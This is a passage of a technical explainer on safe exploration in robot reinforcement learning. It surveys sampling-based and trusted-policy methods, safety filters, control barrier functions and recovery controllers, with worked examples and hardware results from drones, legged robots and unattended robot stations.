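García and Fernández took the simpler approach of staying close to a controller already known to be safe. Their learner adds small random changes to that controller's commands and returns control to it in unfamiliar states. In the tilt example, a cart known to be safe at 1 m/s can vary its cornering speed by at most 0.275 m/s. Even changes that small can carry a machine a long way if they persist from step to step, as they do with correlated noise.

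### Testing each policy on many possible machines

Most robots have to learn a whole policy, not one setting. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, test each candidate policy on a collection of simulated machines, any of which might resemble the real one:

1. The engineer supplies a rough model of the machine and a bound on how wrong it can be. The software draws a set of random models around it from a Gaussian process.
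2. Before each episode, the software trims these models to fit the data collected so far.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost is below the budget, less a safety margin, in every one of the models.
4. It also requires the policy to pass through states where the predictions are still uncertain. If the policy with the highest reward already does so, this requirement changes nothing.
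5. The machine runs the policy for one episode. Exploration ends when no policy that passes the cost test would teach the software enough.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost is within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes that disturbances are independent and normally distributed, and that the rough model's error is a sufficiently regular function within the stated bound. It also assumes that a single policy would keep the expected cost below the budget by some margin on every machine the bound allows. Under further smoothness conditions, exploration ends after a finite number of episodes with a policy close to the best one reachable through a continuous series of safe changes. The method may never find a better policy if every route to it passes through unsafe ones.

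The theorem needs far more computing than any experiment used. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ that one of the random models is close to the real machine, their proof asks for

number of models ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−n·(B²/2 + φ)))

Here n is the number of state variables, B is the bound on the rough model's error, and φ is larger when the match has to be closer. If B²/2 + φ is 5 and δ is 1%, a machine with one state variable needs 682 models, and one with seven needs about 7 quadrillion. The safety margin is also demanding, because it grows with the square of the episode's length. For example, a machine might have one state variable, a position in metres, with random disturbances of 1 cm and episodes of 100 steps. If the budget allows a 1% chance of collision per episode, one of the models has to predict every next position to within 10 nanometres.

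Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of models can be large, but find that far fewer work in practice. They used 30 in simulations of a pendulum and of a cart balancing a pole. Over five runs of each task, the method stayed within the limit in every episode and reached nearly the best possible reward. These runs used a quick sampling method that the theorem doesn't cover. A slower variant, which draws new models from the updated Gaussian process before each episode, slightly exceeded the limit in the cart task.

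They also trained a small remote-controlled race car to reach a target behind a row of tyres. Its controller issued 60 commands a second. The safety constraint set a limit of 15 on the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions, which allowed light contact with the tyres. They first collected 25,000 steps of real driving, about seven minutes, with a safe but mediocre policy. They replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks because it would have been too slow, so no theorem applies to the car. The car improved on the original policy over 75 episodes in each of three runs, and the researchers report that it stayed safe throughout.

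### Keeping a trusted policy in reserve

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, trained the same kind of car with a method called SOOPER, which decides at every step whether the learner may act. It needs a trusted policy that is safe but may be slow. Before each action, the software calculates

cost so far + predicted cost of this action followed by the trusted policy + a penalty for uncertainty

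If the total is below the budget, the learner acts. Otherwise the trusted policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 15, the car has already used 6, and the software predicts a further cost of 5. With an uncertainty penalty of 3 the total is 14, so the learner may go ahead, but with a penalty of 5 the total is 16 and it may not. As data come in, the penalty shrinks and the learner gets more freedom. (The full method also discounts later costs.)

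The learner practises in a simulation built from the collected data. Each simulated run ends where the trusted policy would take over, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the trusted policy would have earned from there. The learner therefore earns more reward by finding routes that are both safe and better than the trusted policy's. A bonus for visiting uncertain states makes it explore.

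Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode with probability 1 − δ. They also prove that the total reward lost during learning, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Some earlier methods guaranteed only a good final policy and could perform badly while learning.

The proofs require normally distributed disturbances and known bounds on how quickly the machine's response, the reward and the cost can change. They also make the strong assumption that, from every state, the trusted policy causes no more cost than the best safe policy would. A policy that drives cautiously from the starting line may be unable to recover from a skid at full speed, which the learner could cause.

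On the real car, the trusted policy came from a physics simulator, and three tyres stood in front of the target. Over five runs, the car ended with about twice the trusted policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. The paper reports that the car again improved without exceeding the limit when the experiment was repeated with a trusted policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

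### Limits that the machine must never break

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, aim for an absolute guarantee. Their machine has no random disturbances, but the software doesn't know exactly how it responds. For each state and action, the software keeps a list of every next state that is still possible. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs that meets two conditions:

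- every state in it is within the limits;
- every possible next state is also in the zone, with at least one permitted action.

A machine that starts in the zone can therefore stay within its limits forever. The software finds the largest such zone, explores all of it, and records what actually happens. It then uses these observations to rule out possibilities outside the zone, which lets the zone grow. The process stops when neither the zone nor the model can improve further.

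Yang and colleagues prove that this expansion is impossible without some assumption about smoothness. The software can collect data only inside the zone, but to enlarge the zone it must rule out possibilities outside it. It does this by assuming that similar actions in similar states have similar results. If the real response is among the possibilities listed at the start, and L is not set too low, the machine always stays within its limits. The zone may stop growing well before it covers everything that is safe.

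Removing every impossible outcome belongs to a class of problems with no known fast method, so the researchers use an approximation that removes only some. Even the approximation can take eight times as long when the number of state-action pairs doubles. They tested the algorithm on three small simulated tasks and report no violations. In simulation they could start the machine in any state, but on hardware a person or another controller would have to put it there.

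### What happens when an assumption fails

All these methods need a safe start. Yang and colleagues show how much this matters in experiments on a simulated body that moves along a line. Its position and speed are whole numbers, and each command changes the speed by at most 2. The true value of L is 1.73.

| What the software knew exactly at the start | L assumed | Rounds of exploration | Share of the truly safe zone found |
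|---|---|---|---|
| States within 2 units of rest, commands up to 1 | 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| The same | 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| The same | 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| The same | 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |
| States within 1 unit of rest, commands up to 1 | 1.73 | 2 | 0.44% |
| Only the state of rest with no command | 1.73 | 1 | 0.04% |

The machine stayed safe but learned almost nothing when it started with too little knowledge. On a simulated pendulum, the algorithm found 52% of the safe zone, but only 10% when the initial uncertainty was a third larger. Overconfidence is worse, because the machine can fail on its first trial if an engineer wrongly believes that the starting point is safe.

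The table also shows how sensitive the method can be to L. Overestimating it by 10% only slowed the exploration, but overestimating it by 16% stopped the exploration almost at once. The whole-number grid probably explains the sudden change, because any L below 2 rules out a next state two units away from that of a neighbouring point, while L = 2 allows it. The researchers recommend starting with a high value and lowering it until the software finds a reasonable zone, without going below the true value. But an engineer who doesn't know the true value has no clear sign of when to stop.

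Setting L too low removes the protection. If the software in the cornering example assumed 5 degrees per metre per second instead of 20, it would allow 2.1 m/s after the first trial, and the cart would tilt by nearly 18 degrees. Danger can also change abruptly. Suppose the inner wheels lift off the floor at 1.45 m/s and the cart falls over. The cart would behave normally in the first three trials and tip over in the fourth. The assumption that danger changes smoothly is least believable at edges, such as a loading dock or the border between dry and wet floor, where the machine most needs protection.

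The proofs also require calibrated uncertainty, meaning that the true response must lie inside the software's margins. Vignola and colleagues tested what happens without it by checking policies only against the average prediction. In simulation, this version broke the limit on both the pendulum and the cart, and on the race car it had higher costs during training than the version that checked all five networks. Using several networks still can't properly replace calibrated margins, because they can all make the same wrong prediction, as in the glass-door example.

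The machine may also be unable to measure danger. On the race car, a motion-capture system supplied the data for calculating the cost. A warehouse cart usually has no such system, and may not detect that it has frightened someone or cracked a bottle inside a box. A faulty sensor can also make a dangerous state look safe. If the tilt sensor reads 2 degrees too low, the cart in the example settles at a speed where its real tilt is 11.5 degrees, while the software shows a safe value.

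Finally, the four proofs assume that the machine and its surroundings don't change. The methods depend heavily on that assumption because they never take back a conclusion. Vignola and colleagues trim each model to fit all earlier margins, Yang and colleagues never restore a possibility they have removed, and Shinde and colleagues keep the lowest upper bound they have calculated so far. Suppose the cart's suspension wears until the tilt is 5v² degrees instead of 4v². At 1.53 m/s the cart now tilts by 11.7 degrees, but the software still uses the old upper bound, which was below 10, so it continues to allow that speed.

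An engineer could raise each upper bound as its measurement ages. If wear adds at most 0.1 degrees a day, the measurement at 1 m/s, with an upper bound of 4.5 degrees, shows that this speed is safe for 55 days. At 1.49 m/s the bound is 9.4 degrees, so the cart has to measure again within six days. Settings close to the limit need the most frequent tests, and the software must stop using any setting whose test is overdue.

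### How much protection an imperfect model gives

Engineers who use these methods can reply that a model doesn't have to satisfy every assumption to be useful. The race car comparison supports them. Both versions started from the same data and neither had a guarantee, but the one that allowed for uncertainty caused less serious collisions.

Simulations support the same conclusion. Vignola and colleagues ran their neural-network version 25 times on each of five tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, and report that it stayed within the limit in every episode. A standard model-based learner without the extra caution exceeded the limit in some tasks. SOOPER met the limit in all five tasks tested by Wendl and colleagues, even though its trusted policies came from simulations with different friction, motor strength or body dimensions. No competing method that also met the limit performed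 better.

Wendl and colleagues also deliberately broke one of their assumptions by adding random errors of up to 0.25 to every command, on a scale from −1 to 1. The errors were not normally distributed, and the trusted policies had trained without them. SOOPER still met the limit in the simulated tasks. In another test, a larger penalty for uncertainty made the learner keep to the limit more reliably, with little loss of reward.

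However, most of these results concern average costs. Wendl and colleagues usually averaged each measurement over 128 simulated runs, which can hide a single run that went badly wrong. The hardware evidence is also limited to small cars and tyres. In their main experiment, Vignola and colleagues ran 225 episodes on the real car and plotted the average cost over three runs. Even if all of those episodes were independent and stayed within the budget, the result would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 1.3% per episode. At that rate, a machine that ran 1,000 episodes would almost certainly fail at least once.

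## Checking each random action before it reaches the machine

Exploration noise can turn a policy's command into a dangerous one, even if the policy has passed every test on a model. A safety filter between the policy and the motors checks each command and changes any that would break a limit. The simplest filters need only the range of a motor, while the most elaborate need a model of how the machine moves or a second controller that can return it to safety.

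### Stopping distance and delay

Suppose a warehouse cart approaches a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m to stop. A simple filter could let every random action through while the cart is more than 0.25 m from the wall, and brake when it gets closer.

But sensors, software and motors take time to respond. If the brakes act 0.1 seconds late and a random action accelerates the cart at 2 m/s² in the meantime, the cart travels 0.11 m and reaches 1.2 m/s. It then needs another 0.36 m to stop, for a total of 0.47 m. A filter that ignores the delay would allow that action when the cart is 0.3 m from the wall, and the cart would hit the wall at 0.82 m/s.

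For a speed v, a delay τ, an acceleration a and a braking rate b, the distance needed is

v·τ + ½·a·τ² + (v + a·τ)²/(2b)

The engineer has to use the strongest acceleration that any random action can produce, because a single bad draw is enough for a collision.

### Clipping and rate limits

Clipping replaces a command outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. It needs no model, but it applies the same range wherever the machine is, so a cart whose speed is clipped to 1 m/s can still drive into a wall at that speed.

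A rate limit restricts how much a command can change from one step to the next. It would have helped on David, the robot whose tendons rubbed against their bearings although every force was within its limits. But a rate limit can also slow an emergency stop. If the cart is accelerating at 2 m/s² and its acceleration can change by only 10 m/s² per second, it takes 0.4 seconds to reach full braking. Even with no other delay, it then needs 0.70 m to stop from 1 m/s instead of 0.25 m. An engineer can avoid this by exempting the brakes from the limit.

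### Shields computed from a discrete model

A shield is a table of the commands allowed in each state. Alshiekh and colleagues brought the method to reinforcement learning in 2018. The software that builds the table reduces the machine's possible states to a finite number and marks those in which the machine has already crashed. It then works backwards, marking every state in which every command could lead to a marked state, until it finds no more.

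Suppose the aisle consists of cells, and the cart's speed is a whole number of cells per step. Each command raises the speed by one, holds it or lowers it by one, and the cart then moves at the new speed. At a speed of 3, the shield looks like this:

| Free cells before the wall | Commands allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | Speed up, hold, slow down |
| 6 to 9 | Hold, slow down |
| 3 to 5 | Slow down |
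| Fewer than 3 | None can prevent a crash |

With seven free cells, for example, the learner can choose randomly between holding its speed and slowing down. The shield can also account for a delay if its states include the commands already on their way to the motors.

The table soon becomes too large for complex machines. A four-legged robot with 12 joints, each with ten possible positions and ten possible speeds, has 10²⁴ states. The cells also require caution, because a cart at the near edge of a cell has less room than one at the far edge.

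### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the table with a formula. The engineer chooses a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the limits, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The constant α sets how fast the machine may use up its remaining margin. Far from the limit, h can fall quickly, but at the limit it can't fall at all. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

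choose the command u that minimises |u − u_proposed|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h

For a machine whose velocity v the software can set directly, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the solution as a formula. Let g be the gradient of h, the direction in which h rises fastest. If g·v is below −α·h, the filter changes the velocity to

v + (−α·h − g·v)·g/|g|²

Suppose h is the cart's distance to the wall, currently 0.5 m, and α is 1 per second. A random command would send the cart towards the wall at 1 m/s and along it at 0.4 m/s. The filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 0.5 m/s and leaves the speed along the wall unchanged.

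A heavy cart can't change its speed instantly, so h has to include the stopping distance. With h = d − v²/4, where d is the distance to the wall, the condition limits the acceleration to at most 2α·h/v − 2. At 1 m/s with α = 2, the cart may accelerate at the full 2 m/s² if the wall is at least 1.25 m away. At 0.75 m it may no longer accelerate, at 0.5 m it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 0.25 m it must brake fully.

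A larger α lets the learner explore closer to the wall but leaves less room for error. With α = 20, the filter still approves full acceleration at 0.35 m, although a cart with the 0.1-second delay may need 0.47 m to stop. Defining h with the longer stopping distance fixes this.

For many machines, nobody has a suitable h. A model predictive safety filter doesn't need one. It uses a model to search for a short sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the proposed command and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the machine safe, even if the model is wrong by up to a stated amount. The search takes time. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) reports that, in simulated drone training, a version with this filter took about 12 milliseconds per training step, compared with 2.3 without it.

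Another option is to train a neural network to do the filtering. The network in *FAITH* (2026) outputs the corrected command directly, which takes much less computation than a search when a robot has many joints. Its training data include randomly drawn commands as well as recorded ones, so they cover commands that a trained policy would rarely propose. But errors in what the network has learned can make its corrections unsafe, so the method has no formal guarantee. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that a learned filter greatly reduced violations during training, also without a formal guarantee.

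### Moving along a constraint surface

Some machines have to stay on a surface, such as a robot arm that slides a mallet across an air-hockey table. The filters above correct an action after the learner has chosen it, but in a method called ATACOM, the learner chooses among directions that run along the surface, so an action cannot point off it. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), by the method's developers, explains that ATACOM can also handle limits such as a table edge. The method adds a variable for the room left before the limit, which turns the limit into an equation and therefore into a surface.

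The machine stays exactly on the surface only if its direction changes continuously. A real controller holds each command for a short time, so the machine moves in a straight line while the surface curves away. Suppose a gripper receives 30 commands a second and should follow a circle with a radius of 1 m at 1 m/s. The first step takes it 0.6 mm outside the circle, and the error grows to 17 mm after one second and 0.73 m after a minute. ATACOM therefore adds a correction that pulls the machine back to the surface.

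The developers tested the method in simulation on a simple flat robot and a model of a Kuka arm. The learner picked up good policies quickly, and violations were small but not zero. The method needs limits that depend on quantities the robot controls directly, such as its joint positions. It also checks only one step at a time, so a robot can still get trapped over several steps. The developers compare this to prey that avoids each predator at every moment but is still trapped by the group. A cart could likewise avoid every person in an aisle and still end up boxed in.

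### Handing over to a recovery controller

A recovery controller lets the learner's actions through unchanged until the machine is close to failure, then takes over completely. The engineer needs to know how close to failure the machine can get before the controller can no longer prevent it.

Researchers at Google tried this on a real four-legged robot, the 12.7 kg Unitree A1. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, let the recovery controller take over when any of these conditions held:

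- the body was lower than 0.2 m or higher than 0.3 m;
- it tilted by more than 0.26 radians (15 degrees) sideways or lengthwise;
- it moved sideways faster than 0.5 m/s, or rolled faster than 0.5 radians a second.

If control returned to the learner as soon as the robot was back within these limits, the learner might push it out again. The method therefore uses a simplified model of the robot to predict what the learner would do next, and returns control only if the robot stays within the limits for a set time in that prediction. In a simulated task in which a heavier robot learned to walk with its feet close together, predicting further ahead reduced falls but gave the learner less time in control.

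| Time predicted before control returns | Falls | Uses of the recovery controller | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 0.16 seconds | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 0.32 seconds | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL, an earlier method with a learned danger estimate | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

The real robot's computer was too slow for these predictions, so the recovery controller simply kept control for one second each time. The robot learned three tasks:

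| Task on the real robot | Training data | Falls | Share of steps under the recovery controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 minutes | 0 | From 20% to nearly 0 |
| Walking with the feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% at first, then less |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | From 82.5% to 67.5% |

The paper gives the last number of falls as "less than 5", and *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) gives it as four. The robot learned a gait that used 34% less energy than its standard trot, and in the second task it brought its feet 41% closer together.

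These are good results for 2022, but 74 minutes without a fall is too short to rule out a true rate of one fall every 25 minutes. In the balancing task, the robot fell about once every seven minutes, even though the recovery controller was in charge for most of the steps. The researchers also adjusted the takeover limits beforehand by running a random policy on the real robot, so finding the limits itself required random exploration.

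### Compliance, for actions that get through

No filter catches everything, so it also helps to limit the damage a bad action can do. If the cart from the first example weighs 300 kg and hits the wall at 0.82 m/s, it has about 100 joules of kinetic energy. A spring bumper that compresses by 1 cm would produce a peak force of about 20,000 newtons, and one that compresses by 5 cm about 4,000. The softer bumper may save the cart and the wall, but 4,000 newtons can still seriously injure a person.

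Software can make a robot arm behave like a spring. In *SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024), a Franka arm pushed a peg through a maze it could sense only by touch. At each step, the learner chose a movement of up to 3 cm in each direction and a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre. If a wall blocks a 3 cm movement along one axis, the arm presses with 9 newtons at the lowest stiffness and 30 at the highest. A neural network estimated the risk of each action from the measured forces, and a recovery policy replaced actions rated too risky. In simulation, the combination did better than versions without the recovery policy or with a fixed stiffness, and the trained policy then worked on the real arm without further training.

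Softness produced by software depends on the same sensors and computer that may have failed to stop the action, whereas a physical spring responds at once and works without power.

### Noise that has no upper limit

The proofs of robust control cover only disturbances up to a size specified beforehand, as Brunke and colleagues explain. Gaussian noise eventually exceeds any such limit. At 30 draws a second, it exceeds five standard deviations about every 16 hours and six about every 196 days. In a fleet of 100 carts, the noise would exceed six standard deviations on some cart about every two days.

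Unbounded exploration noise is harmless if the filter receives the command with the noise already added, because the filter can correct a large draw like any other bad command. The safety proof fails if the software adds the noise after the filter, or if the filter plans several steps ahead and treats future noise as a bounded disturbance.

Engineers can choose the distribution of exploration noise, unlike that of disturbances such as wind or a bumpy floor. The software can truncate the noise by drawing again whenever a value is too large. With a cut-off at 2σ, it repeats about one draw in 22, and the standard deviation falls to 0.88σ. This reduces exploration only slightly and gives the proof a firm bound on the noise.

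If the noise is correlated over time, the software has to limit the final noise value rather than only the fresh draws. When successive values have a correlation of 0.9 and the software truncates only the fresh draws at 2σ, a run of draws in the same direction can still push the noise to 8.7σ.

Truncation can't help with randomness in the machine itself. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) claimed that one common type of barrier function keeps a machine safe with probability 1 under Gaussian noise. Clark later co-wrote *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023), which refutes this claim with a simple counterexample and explains the error in the proof.

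The ordinary barrier function condition limits only the average movement towards the edge, so noise can still carry the machine across. A cart holding its position 1 cm from a limit, while random bumps move it by a typical 1 cm per step, has a 16% chance of crossing at the next step. Another type of barrier function does guarantee safety with probability 1, as So and colleagues prove, but they also discuss the role of unlimited control forces in such guarantees, and real motors have limits. *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) claims only that a machine with Gaussian noise stays safe with high probability.

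### Corrected actions pile up at the boundary

A filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one can turn many unsafe actions into the same safe action. Suppose the cart is 0.5 m from the wall and must brake at 1 m/s² or more. The policy's output is zero acceleration, and exploration adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The filter then changes 84% of the random commands to exactly −1 m/s².

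The cart keeps trying the same action, which is bad for learning. That action also leaves no safety margin, so if the brakes are slightly weaker than the filter was designed for, 84% of the commands are too weak.

The software can instead redraw the noise until the command is safe. In this example, the cart would brake at 1.5 m/s² on average rather than 1.1, and the commands would vary. The learning algorithm must then account for the altered distribution, and the software must quickly determine which commands are safe.

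### Switching between the learner and the filter

If a policy keeps choosing actions that would take the machine past a limit, the filter keeps pushing it back, and the machine jerks back and forth near the limit. Engineers call this chattering. The rapid reversals wear gears and can also undermine the safety proof. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, point out that engineers may have measured the model's error during calmer movement. Fast reversals can produce larger errors than the filter allows for, and the machine may then exceed the limit.

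The tests used a Crazyflie, a small drone. With a filter that minimised only the next correction, the real drone swung back and forth near the limit by 16.3 cm on average. A second version of the filter predicted the policy's next ten commands and minimised all the corrections together. It steered earlier and more gently, and the swings shrank to 3.6 cm.

Random exploration makes this kind of prediction harder because the filter doesn't have the upcoming random values. But the software generates the noise itself, so it could draw the next ten values in advance and pass them to the filter.

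### Limits that hold only at the sampling instants

Engineers often design a filter for continuous time and then run it on a computer that checks the machine at intervals. With 30 checks a second, a robot hand moving at 3 m/s travels 10 cm between checks, so it can hit a post 5 cm wide even if it is clear of the post at both checks.

The hand is never more than 5 cm of travel from the nearest check, so a 5 cm safety margin around the post would prevent this. Checking 300 times a second would reduce the margin to 5 mm. Yang, Werner and colleagues prove that, for barrier functions, the error caused by sampling shrinks as the steps get shorter, and they suggest steps of at most 0.01 seconds. Their result covers only the sampling instants, so a margin is still needed.

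### Which action the learner should record

Suppose the policy proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the filter makes the cart brake at 1 m/s² instead. The cart stays clear of the wall and receives a reward. The software can record that reward with either the proposed action or the executed one.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the part of the software that estimates values on the executed actions, because otherwise it attributes results to actions the machine never took. Records of executed actions show the effects of braking but not of accelerating towards the wall, so the learner has to estimate the value of accelerating without data and may overestimate it.

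Recording the proposed action also makes sense if the engineer treats the filter as part of the machine. "Accelerate" then means "ask for acceleration and get whatever the filter allows". Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that on-policy algorithms have to record the proposed action. Their updates depend on how likely the current policy was to choose the recorded action, and the policy may almost never choose the filter's correction. Off-policy algorithms can record either the proposed action or the corrected one.

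When a design treats the filter as part of the machine, all proposals that the filter corrects to the same action earn the same reward, so the rewards don't train the learner to favor slightly unsafe proposals over very unsafe ones. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They compare this design with one that builds the correction into the policy. Action aliasing harms the second design more, because a small change to an unsafe proposal may leave the executed action unchanged, which gives the learner no signal about which way to improve.

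The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the correction:

reward − p·(proposed action − executed action)²

Proposing +2 when the filter allows only −1 then brings a penalty of 9p, while proposing 0 brings a penalty of p. This encourages the learner to move towards the safe range even while the filter prevents any accident. Markgraf and colleagues found that with suitable penalties, the built-in design could match or outperform the other.

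### Learners that come to rely on the filter

A policy trained with a filter that corrects every mistake may never learn to avoid mistakes itself. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated Crazyflie to fly a figure of eight, then tested the policies with and without the filter. The best possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
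| No filter and no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight p = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, p = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, p = 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a penalty of p = 1, the policy had the best return while the filter was on, but almost none once it was removed. Larger penalties prevented this drop in return, but every policy still broke the limits when it flew without the filter.

Yang, Werner and their colleagues found the same dependence on the filter in a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. After training with a filter but no penalty, the robot succeeded in 98.8% of 1,000 test environments with the filter and 38.7% without it. A robot that had never had a filter succeeded in 51.4%. Training with both the filter and a penalty raised the success rate without the filter to 92.7%. Training with the penalty alone gave 91.9%, so the penalty accounts for nearly all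 of the improvement in the finished policy. The filter mainly helped by preventing collisions during training, which the penalty alone did not do.

The opposite mismatch occurs when engineers add a filter to a policy that trained without one. The filter pushes the machine into states that the policy hardly ever saw in training, where it is more likely to make further mistakes. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this problem in robots that learn from demonstrations. One existing remedy is to brake along the planned path, which keeps the robot in familiar states but leaves it stuck if something blocks the path. The paper instead proposes training on demonstrations that reach the goal by different routes, so that the policy can continue after the filter diverts it.

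### Violations in simulation and on hardware

In simulation, filters can remove nearly all violations with little loss of performance. While learning to fly a figure of eight, the Crazyflie broke a limit on 82.8% of training steps without a filter or penalty. It did so on 0.22% of steps with the filter, a penalty, and starting positions that the filter had checked. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers let the filter exceed a limit slightly when it could find no command that met every limit. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), across three training runs, a cart balancing a pole broke its limits on 23% of steps after ordinary training and on none with the filter, with the same return.

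Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained their policies in simulation, then flew each one five times on a real Crazyflie drone with the filter on. Training with the filter and p = 1 gave a return of 316 out of a possible 375, compared with 264 when training without a filter or penalty. The paper's violation rates come from the simulated training, so they don't show how safe it would be to explore on the drone itself.

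The flights also show how a guarantee can weaken when a method is used on real hardware. The filter's proof requires an upper bound on the model's error. The largest error the researchers measured on this task was 0.127, but because of outliers they set the bound at 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations. The filter worked well enough for the flights, although some measured errors were more than twice the bound.

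In 2025, Yang, Werner and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation with both a filter and a penalty. They then switched the filter off on the real robot, partly because noisy sensor estimates make a filter difficult to run on hardware. The robot walked around obstacles even when it was commanded to walk toward them, and it climbed stairs 0.3 m high on which a policy trained without these measures stumbled. They do not report a count of violations over repeated runs, and there were no interventions to count because the filter was off.

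## Exploration in machines now in use, and the rules that apply

The humanoid that Yang, Werner and colleagues trained explored in simulation and then walked with a fixed policy. Kris De Asis, a researcher at the Openmind Research Institute in the United States, told the Global Times (2026) that many robots learn from demonstrations, remote control or simulation, and that their behaviour is largely fixed afterwards. Some machines now practise on real hardware, a few of them unattended. Their developers usually explain how they limit the robots' movements but publish much less about the random part of the commands or how often something breaks.

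### Robots that practise unattended

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes eight robot stations built by researchers from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. Each station has two arms, cameras, a computer and a coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs programs. The agent studies the results of earlier attempts, changes the training code and tries the new version on the robot. The tasks include pushing a T-shaped block into position, inserting pins into 4 mm holes and plugging graphics cards into a motherboard.

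Exploration takes place at two levels. The agents try different training methods, such as imitation, reinforcement learning and hand-written control programs, and drop the ones that do badly. Reinforcement learning normally also adds random variation to the robot's movements. The paper gives no figure for this variation, and the agents are allowed to rewrite the training code that would set it.

Two safeguards limit what the arms can do:

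- An arm that leaves its permitted region, or moves in a way the limits forbid, fails the attempt at once and returns to the start automatically.
- The gripper closes with a limited force instead of closing to a fixed width, so it stalls when a part is misaligned.

Xiao and colleagues say that limiting the force is essential because no human is there to intervene. The coding agents first write the motion limits themselves, with human feedback. The limits then become part of a fixed interface that the agents can use but not change.

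The motion limit takes effect only after the arm has crossed it. The policy issues 30 commands a second, so a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s travels 1.7 cm between commands and needs more distance to stop. The limit must therefore be set well short of anything the arm could hit. The force limit applies to the gripper, while the six joints of each arm follow position targets, so if an elbow swings towards a camera stand, only the motion limit protects the stand.

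Using eight robots instead of one cut the time needed to reach a nearly perfect success rate at inserting pins from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Xiao and colleagues report success rates of up to 99%, but they count an attempt as successful if the robot finishes the task within eight retries. If the tries were independent, a robot with a 56% chance of failing each one would still succeed within eight tries 99% of the time. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how often a pin struck the edge of a hole.

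They measured the share of time the robots were working and found that it fell as the fleet grew. They attribute the lost time to the agents reading logs, writing code and summarising each other's work. They give no figures for repairs, broken parts, exceeded limits or visits by staff.

A "robot kindergarten" opened in Beijing on 1 September 2026. Tashan Technology, a maker of touch sensors, runs it with a team led by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. The robots try movements, and if one walks into a wall, it records the collision and tries again. Starting with no prior knowledge, a small spider-like robot learned to move forward in about 40 minutes, close to the hour the Open Ant needed.

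The main safeguard there appears to be the building. Sutton said the aim is a safe environment, with robots and surroundings designed for learning. De Asis said hardware is an immediate bottleneck because a robot has to be robust enough to survive its own mistakes. The Global Times report does not explain how the robots choose the movements they try or who can stop them, and gives no figures for damage.

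### Robots with a person watching

Other projects rely on an operator to stop a bad movement. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), a fleet of robots runs the latest version of a policy while training continues. Operators judge when a robot needs correcting, and the software stores their commands as ordinary experience. The number of interventions therefore depends on how cautious the operators are as well as on how well the robots perform. Every robot receives each update, so if a new version handles some rare situation worse than the old one, the whole fleet has that weakness until the next update.

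*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), on learning across 96 robots, uses a method for training a single robot as a comparison. In this method, operators label each attempt as a success or a failure. When part of the task proves difficult, they take over that part for five to ten attempts, then go back to labelling. In the paper, the controller runs at its mean, without exploration noise, and the result goes through the same limiting step as in training.

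The clearest rules for when a person should step in come from construction. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), an experienced installer watches a robot learn to fit parts together. The installer takes over when contact forces build up, when a part wedges deep into an opening, or when the robot is unlikely to free itself before the attempt ends. The installer does not correct movements that are only slightly inefficient.

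The installer also sometimes deliberately puts the robot in an awkward position, such as slightly out of line with the opening, so it can practise recovering at low risk. Random exploration would rarely reach such positions in the time available. A person can therefore replace part of the random search if they know which situations matter and notice in time when a part is starting to wedge.

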